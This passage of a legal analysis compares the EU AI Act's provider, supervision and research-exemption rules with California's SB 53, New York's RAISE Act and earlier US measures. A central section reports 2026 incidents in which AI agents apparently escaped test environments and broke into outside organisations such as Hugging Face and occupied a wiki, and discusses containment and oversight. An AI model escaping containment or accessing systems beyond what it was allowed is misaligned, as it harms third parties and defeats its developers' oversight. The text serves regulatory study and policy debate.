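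If the retailer becomes the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that system but still has to cooperate. Under the amended Article 25, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. A company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is mainly useful to companies that sell general chatbots and assistants, not to the Lyon firm, whose tool is already high-risk.

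### A recruiter with an ordinary chatbot

When a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the question of who provides a high-risk system has three possible answers.

The chatbot's developer is one, unless it has consistently excluded hiring as a use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's draft guidelines as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment in their marketing. A developer that has not consistently excluded hiring would have the same duties as the Lyon firm.

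If the developer has consistently excluded hiring from the chatbot's permitted uses, the employer may count as the provider, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. Schnurr considers this clear when a company builds a recruiting tool on a general system, using a prepared prompt to turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. It is less clear when staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills but do the ranking themselves.

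The last possibility is that nobody is the provider. If the recruiter's request does not change the chatbot's purpose, the chatbot is not high-risk, and the employer has none of the duties that the high-risk rules place on deployers. The employer does not have to tell applicants about the chatbot or explain the chatbot's role to those it rejects, although equality and data protection law still apply.

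Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, but the concern is reasonable. An employer should not need a conformity assessment just because someone in the personnel department summarised a transcript. Ranking applicants is different, because a list of the best five out of 50 largely decides who gets an interview.

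However, treating the employer as the provider would be harsh. The developer that excluded hiring as a use owes the employer no help under Article 25(2), and few employers could meet a provider's duties alone. The rule would in practice ban employers from ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot, and those that wanted software for this would have to buy a tool made for it. That seems acceptable, as long as the Commission says so clearly in its guidelines and employers do not first learn of it from an investigation.

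Agents complicate the matter further. If a manager asks an assistant with access to the company's files to arrange interviews for a vacancy, the assistant might rank the applicants on its own to decide whom to invite. Schnurr observes that Article 25 is better suited to deliberate decisions about how to use a system than to purposes that emerge from the system's autonomous behaviour. The best basis for holding the employer responsible is probably that it chose to give the assistant access to the applications.

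### Who supervises the tool and the model

A French authority could investigate the Lyon firm's tool, as national authorities do for most AI systems, while the AI Office would deal with the American developer. If the French authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it.

The Digital Omnibus changed this division for companies that make both the model and the system built on it. If the American developer sold its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office alone would supervise the developer's compliance for both the tool and the model. The same applies if one company makes the model and another in the same corporate group makes the system. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and AI in regulated products such as lifts. They also remain responsible for employers that use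 the developer's tool, so a rejected applicant's complaint might involve both a national authority and the AI Office.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

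The change makes sense for products like ChatGPT, because the AI Office already has information about the underlying model, and 27 national authorities would otherwise have to collect it separately. But two hiring tools with the same risks can now have different supervisors depending on who trained the model. The AI Office also gets more work. The amended Act includes a promise of adequate resources, but the amount depends on the EU's normal budget procedure.

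The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms. One such system is Grok, the assistant on the social network X. Misuse of Grok helped bring about another change to the Act.

### The 2026 ban on non-consensual intimate images

Early in 2026, Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, which caused an international outcry (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Lawmakers responded by adding two prohibitions to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

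The Act's other rules were poorly suited to this harm. A general image generator has no intended purpose on the high-risk list, and the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Labelling an image as AI-made does little for the person shown in it. The duties for systemic risk cover only the most advanced models, and much weaker ones can produce such images. The recitals of the amending law cite an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition and a wish to clarify companies' obligations.

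A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce that material without significant technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Lawmakers expressly left providers free to develop the technical ability to generate images, so the ban applies to the release and use of systems rather than to research.

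A provider without adequate safeguards therefore cannot avoid the ban just by forbidding misuse in its terms of service. A chatbot's developer, however, can avoid the high-risk duties if its documents consistently exclude use in hiring. Requiring technical safeguards is easier to justify for the banned use than for hiring, because ranking job applicants is legal and a chatbot that refused to do it would also block legitimate work.

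Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing such material. Someone who does this privately is not a deployer under the Act, so criminal law has to deal with most individual offenders. The ban also covers systems, not models by themselves. A company that puts a downloaded model behind a website is clearly a provider, but it is less certain whether someone who publishes only the model is one.

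On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Small independent websites, unlike Grok, are generally the responsibility of national authorities. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

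## The 2026 agent break-ins and the exemption for research

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The same month, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

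The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks. But the Act excludes research and testing before release, and these break-ins happened during tests. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applied to them.

### The Commission's powers since August

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

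A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules, including how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts to evaluate it, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

The AI Office unit responsible for this work had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

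The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face break-in came days before the Commission's new powers took effect on 2 August. OpenAI and Anthropic already had duties in July, but the Commission could not yet fine them, so either could argue that a fine for a July test would be retroactive. The Commission could avoid part of this problem by examining what the companies did after that date, for example whether they reassessed the risks and better isolated their test environments.

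### Requests in August and October

Press reports date the Commission's requests for information to both August and October, probably because it sent more than one round.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Such requests can lead to a formal investigation, but they are not accusations of a breach.

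The August round left out some leading developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. She did not name the developers, but they may have included OpenAI and Anthropic, which would explain why both received requests later.

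The broadcaster Euronews made those later requests public on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to both companies about the break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

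Virkkunen gave two speeches on the subject that month. On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members advise the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen described three topics in the first requests: external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot leave.

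The same day, Virkkunen called the EU's existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But Euronews reported that the panel's experts told her that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

Five days later, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow them. She again did not name any companies.

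On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", Stanciuc reported on 6 December. It has not found that either company broke the law.

The AI Office can ask these questions without first settling whether the Act covers tests, because both companies have models on the EU market and how they contain an agent during a test reveals a good deal about how they manage risks in general. A fine for the break-ins themselves would require settling whether the Act covers tests.

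### The case against coverage

The main obstacle to applying the Act to the break-ins is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Euronews, the break-ins happened during tests of models that were not yet on the EU market.

Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the "AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." Scannell thinks lawmakers never had in mind an agent that escapes during a test. The history of the text supports this, since the exclusion for research dates from when the draft mainly regulated finished products.

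Article 2(1)(a) leads to the same result. It applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. If lawmakers had wanted to cover models that a company uses only internally, they could have added "putting into service" for those models. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

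That definition weakens what looks like the best reply, that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "development". If a model in testing is not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, it cannot be one with systemic risk either, so Article 55 does not apply to it. On this reading, a provider's duties under Article 55 start only once it has released the model, though it must then also examine things that happened earlier.

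The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the requirements. The laboratory test did not become a real-world test when the agent reached Hugging Face, because the developer had lost control of the agent and was not trying it out for those purposes.

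### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Before the break-ins, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, worked through the opposing arguments in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The paper covers models that a developer uses itself but does not offer to customers. The most capable models are often used only internally for a while. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

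Pistillo's most persuasive argument has four steps:

1. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU, so it does not require a customer.
2. A developer that wants its staff to get much use out of a model normally builds it into a system, by adding tools, an interface and permission to act.
3. When staff in the EU start using that system, the developer has put it into service.
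4. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system of its own that is on the market or in service.

The model duties would then apply even though Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting a model into service. The last step relies on Recital 97 for what counts as placing a model on the market, which Article 2(1)(a) leaves open. A recital is not binding by itself, but using one to clarify a term like this is normal.

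Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that internal use is itself a form of placing on the market. The Act defines that term through supply "in the course of a commercial activity". In the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, this phrase means supply in a business-related context, and in an EU regulation on products linked to deforestation, it includes use in a trader's own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would give "placing on the market" almost the same meaning as "putting into service", when lawmakers presumably had a reason for using two terms.

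The Act could also apply to an American developer through its rules for AI systems, in two ways. If employees in Paris use the developer's internal system, the developer might count as a deployer located in the EU. The Act also covers foreign providers if people use their system's output in the EU, for instance when a model in California produces research results and the company sends them to its Paris office. The duties for models are less certain to follow, because Recital 97 requires the system to be on the market or in service.

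The weak point is the Act's geographic scope. A system put into service for a company's own use falls under the Act only if that use is "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that nobody knows how strictly courts will read the phrase. A developer in San Francisco might therefore avoid the Act by letting only its American staff use its newest model and keeping the results in the US. The model would be no less likely to escape and could still harm a European company.

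### What "always" can mean

Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own model from the model duties, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

It would go too far to read "always" as covering a frontier model from the first day of training, whether or not anyone ever sells or uses it. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret an article but does not let them override it, and Article 2(8) clearly excludes some testing. The recital also excludes models used solely for research before release.

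A more modest reading is that "always" limits the exemption just before it. A company that uses a frontier model internally would then have model duties even if the work is not essential to any product, while a company that uses an ordinary model to sort its own invoices would have none. This reading gives the word an effect without contradicting the articles, and it fits Pistillo's argument well. It does not extend the duties to a model that the developer has only tested.

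### Research on a model and research by a model

A developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models developed and put into service purely for scientific research. Frontier developers increasingly use their models to do AI research, so a broad reading would exempt much of their internal use.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's analysis, reads the exclusion as applying only if science is the sole purpose of both training the model and using it. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's regulation on chemicals, which refers to experiments under controlled conditions and on a laboratory scale. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would qualify. So would a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a tendency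 to deceive, so that they can study it. A model that helps build a company's next commercial model would not qualify, because the research is aimed at a product.

This is convincing for the large general models that companies intend to sell. Recital 25 supports it by keeping any other AI system used to carry out research subject to the Act. However, Apollo Research accepts that the Commission might extend the exclusion to research on the scale of CERN's particle accelerator, and a frontier developer could then try to present its work as that kind of science.

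Article 2(8) therefore covers research on a model before anyone uses it, but not research done with a model already in use. A developer would need Article 2(6) for that. The same model can go from the first situation to the second within a week, if engineers test it on Monday and have it write training software on Friday.

Pistillo argues that the Article 2(8) exemption ends when a model is first deployed, inside or outside the company, because later tests no longer take place before the model is in service. Whether the Act applied to the 2026 break-ins could therefore depend on whether staff in the EU were already using the models for ordinary work when the tests took place, which has little to do with the danger. If they were, the Act arguably applied, but if the tests came first, the Act did not cover them even on Pistillo's reading.

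The Commission may have an easier way to show that the exclusion does not apply. Its guidelines treat a model and all later versions that the same developer trains from it as one model. If an agent in a test ran on an unreleased version of a model that was already on sale, the test did not take place before the model's release. The exclusion would then not apply, regardless of who had used the new version or where. The Commission would need to know which pre-training run each model came from, and could easily ask for this in a request for information.

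### Whether an escape counts as release

The Commission has given two different accounts of its position. In September it told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement. In October an anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

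The two statements are compatible if the duties apply throughout but the Commission chooses to act only when a test causes damage outside the test. The Commission would still have to explain how the duties can apply during a test that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act.

The weakest argument for coverage is that an escape changes the legal position. Placing on the market and putting into service both involve supplying a product, and nobody supplied the agents to Hugging Face. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer put an agent into service when the agent escaped. The argument would also make a breach depend on luck, because if two developers ran equally careless tests, only the one whose agent happened to reach a company with European customers would have broken EU law.

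The comparison with a virus better supports an argument for new legislation. Rules on dangerous viruses apply to the laboratory before anything leaks, because afterwards it is too late. That is a good reason to regulate the testing of frontier models, but lawmakers would have to write such a rule, since Article 2(8) generally exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market or put into service.

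Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. Gori attributes the difficulty to the Act's origin as product legislation. Product laws are written for goods that stay in the factory until the manufacturer ships them.

In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for programmers. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. A report would have been due only if the Act applied to the models in that test, so the Commission seems to hold the broader view, at least for reporting.

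OpenAI did file a report about another case. Its agents had occupied an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received the report. A company may file a report as a precaution, so the filing is only weak evidence that OpenAI considers itself bound.

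### Three models under both readings

On the narrow reading, which is close to Scannell's, the duties for a model start with its release. On the broader reading, which is Pistillo's, they can also start when the developer begins to use the model internally in the EU.

| Situation | Duties start with release | Internal use can also start the duties |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tests a model in July and releases it in October | None in July. From October, the developer must show that it dealt with risks from development | May apply in July, if staff in the EU already used the model |
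| The company uses a model itself and never releases it | None | The same duties as for a released model, if the use is in the EU |
| The developer trains a model and never uses it | None | None |

The readings differ least when a developer tests a model and later releases it. Under Recital 97, the exclusion for research does not release a developer from complying once the model comes to market. In October the AI Office could ask what the developer learned from a July break-in and whether it had changed its test environment since. If the developer ignored the incident in its risk assessment, it would breach Article 55 even on the narrow reading, because the model is on sale. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources made a similar point, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

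The readings differ mostly in what they require developers to report. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. On the narrow reading, a developer whose model breaks into another company in July does not have to report to the AI Office until October, if at all. By then, a report would do little to help other companies with the same weakness in their systems, or other developers about to run a similar test. For that reason alone, the narrow reading is a poor fit for incidents like those of 2026, though it may still be the correct reading of the law.

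Suppose a developer uses its best model only internally for a year, to write software and design a successor, and sells only the successor. On the narrow reading, the AI Office would learn about the first model mainly through the successor's Model Report, because signatories of the Code have to describe how they use other models in development. The office could not require the developer to test the first model or protect it from theft.

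On Pistillo's reading, the developer would have to do both, provided that some of the use is in the EU. It would also have to examine whether the model can automate AI research, since the Code lists this ability as a source of systemic risk. This is the better result, because a model with access to the company's own software and computers can do damage there that a customer's chatbot could not, and outsiders cannot notice a problem. The text of the Act allows this reading but does not require it, and because the reading covers only use "in the Union", a developer could avoid these duties by keeping its internal use outside the EU. California's law on frontier models avoids the dispute by explicitly mentioning internal use.

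**A model that is trained but never released or used** falls outside the Act on both readings. Storing the parameters is not deployment of any kind, so Pistillo's argument does not apply. Only the Commission's statement about the whole lifecycle would bring the model under the Act, and that statement is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8).

An unused model still poses a risk because a thief can copy it, and developers will have done some testing on most of the models they abandon. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network during a test and the developer then cancels the release, the model never comes to market and the exclusion continues to apply. The more alarming the test, the more likely the developer is to cancel the release. A developer may therefore not have to account for how it developed a dangerous model that it shelved, even though it would have to do so for a slightly flawed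 model that it released.

The AI Office's strongest powers would not help in such a case, because the office cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut a model down and moved on to another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

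The AI Office still has some power over a developer that sells other models, because the company is likely to use the same test environments, security staff and procedures for all of them. If an unreleased model escapes, the AI Office can ask whether the same weakness affects the models on the market and require the company to fix it. In practice, the fix would also improve the handling of unreleased models. This approach would not work for a company that had never released anything in the EU, such as a new laboratory that trains a frontier model in secret.

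The Commission would therefore be safest basing any formal case on the models that the companies sell, including how the companies assessed those models' risks and whether they dealt with the weaknesses that the break-ins exposed. A case that depended on the escape itself would probably lead to a long court dispute over Article 2(8), which the Commission could well lose. If the EU wants to regulate tests of agents directly, it should amend the article. It could end the exemption for tests in which a highly capable model could reach outside computers, and most research would still be exempt.

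### Who compensates the victims

A fine under the AI Act would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. The Act contains no rules on compensation, so victims of a break-in would have to seek it under other laws.

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It is of limited use here because only individuals can claim under it, so a company cannot claim when an agent breaks into its servers. A manufacturer can also argue in its defence that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it.

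A company would probably have to sue under national law and prove negligence. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made this easier, partly by letting courts order developers to disclose evidence, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the break-ins have led to new calls for such a law, and Benifei is among those who see a gap in the law.

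When an agent causes harm during a test, it is at least clear whom to sue, because the same company trained the model, set up the environment and decided how much access to give the agent. When a hiring tool discriminates, the model's developer, the firm that built the tool and the employer can each blame the others. But the company that runs a test also holds nearly all the records of what went wrong.

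## Frontier developer laws in California and New York

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, had been in force since January 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. New York had also passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply to a company because it trains a very large model, regardless of how its customers use the model. This approach goes back to a 2023 federal order and a much stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

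### The federal reporting order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government demand information from industry for national defence. A company had to tell the government if it was training or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It also had to describe how it protected the training run and the finished parameters, and share the results of its safety tests.

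The order therefore covered models that never reached the market, but it required only reports and gave officials no power to stop a model. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 exceeded that threshold, although it does not qualify as a general-purpose model under the European Commission's test.

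President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules. The threshold remained in state bills, whose drafters took it from the order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have gone much further than the federal order. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

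The main duties began before training. Digital Trends reported that the developer needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut everything down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. A developer could therefore have published its model without breaking this rule, although the shutdown would then have been of little use.

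After training the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally, except to train or evaluate it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train such a model.

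California's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it might have helped them in an ordinary negligence case, because they could have compared the developer's conduct with its own protocol.

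Lawmakers softened the bill before the final votes by dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury. It then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It adds that the bill would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Newsom was using the main argument for regulating AI by use against a bill that regulated how models are developed.

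The argument is sound for many everyday harms. A model endangers almost nobody when it suggests recipes, but it can discriminate against thousands of people when it ranks job applicants. A rule based on the size of the model treats both uses alike. It also misses small models used for important decisions.

But the objection is wrong about who would have had to comply. SB 1047 placed the duties for each model on its developer, so a recipe website that licensed the model would have had none and would not have needed a safety protocol, though it might have paid a little more for the model.

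The objection also fails for harm that occurs before deployment. A list of high-risk settings would probably not have included the test environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Newsom also warned that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". That concern supports adding rules for, say, biological design tools, but it is a poor reason to leave large models without any. His first objection implies that the bill covered too many harmless activities, while this one implies that it covered too few dangerous models. A law based on each system's actual risk could in theory answer both, but nobody knows how to measure that risk before training, when SB 1047's first duties would have applied.

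Newsom's request for more evidence was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, because few people had tested duties like these. He agreed in the message that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies regardless of where customers deploy the model. This suggests that SB 1047's strict duties and penalties mattered more to the governor than its failure to distinguish between uses.

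### SB 53 and the companies it covers

California's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (California Legislature, 2025). A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

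Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. SB 53 is therefore close to the hybrid law that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The revenue test protects start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still be exempt from most of the law.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then adds, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased parameters. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a report on the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

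These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The definition does not cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects 100,000 women, however much income they lose.

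The law expressly covers a developer's internal use of its own models, even if it never releases them. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. In the EU, whether a developer has any duties for a purely internal model depends on a disputed reading of several articles and a recital.

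SB 53 applies in part even to a model that a developer trains and then shelves, because the developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased parameters. California's lawmakers could settle these cases in a few lines because they were writing a law about developers, whereas the EU's drafters had added models to a law built around products.

### The weakness of self-written rules

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, but a framework with few commitments is hard to violate. The EU's Code of Practice also lets developers set their own risk tiers, but it prescribes more of the process, including outside evaluation in most cases.

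Lawmakers added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, CSIS reports, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside auditors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Whistleblower protection also became narrower. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who notices that a test environment is open to the internet may not qualify, even though they might be the first to see the problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that limited who is eligible. Large developers must still provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers.

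The case for these weak duties is that officials still know too little to write better ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies choose their own practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable start, as long as the disclosures cover the incidents lawmakers would learn most from.

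### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 and would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to CSIS, an early draft also required outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

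Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, who passed them in 2026. The amended text drops the ban and follows SB 53 on most points, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test, the published framework and the treatment of internal use. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

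New York kept some differences. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 normally allows 15 days. The act also creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement with the office. This is a modest version of the bank-style supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But the act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

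Other states have used the same approach. In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside evaluation, a duty that both California and New York had dropped. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share much of the same structure.

### Comparison with the EU

The American texts and the EU AI Act differ most in what makes them apply and how much a violation can cost:

| Law | Trigger | Reach into development | Maximum penalty | Authority |
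|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 federal order (revoked) | Training, or planning to train, with over 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and tests | None in the order itself | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Starting to train with over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown ability before training | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Attorney general and a new state board |
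| SB 53 | Starting to train with over 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Published framework, including security and internal use | $1 million per violation | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Office in the Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Mainly release in the EU; the law presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations | Risk assessment and security from the start of the large pre-training run | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | AI Office |

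A San Francisco developer that trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations would have all the EU's systemic-risk duties but no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which no authority in California or New York can do. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

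The EU also learns about a model earlier, because SB 53 does not require a company to announce that it is training one. California's law, however, clearly applies before release, so the state can act during development, but it has few requirements to enforce. The EU requires much more of developers but may have to wait until a model is released before it can impose those requirements.

A $1 million penalty matters little to a company whose training run costs $1 billion. Publicity about the penalty may hurt more, especially if the company sells its models to banks and governments. Even so, a developer that expected a rule to delay its best model by a month would save money by breaking the rule and paying the penalty.

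### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

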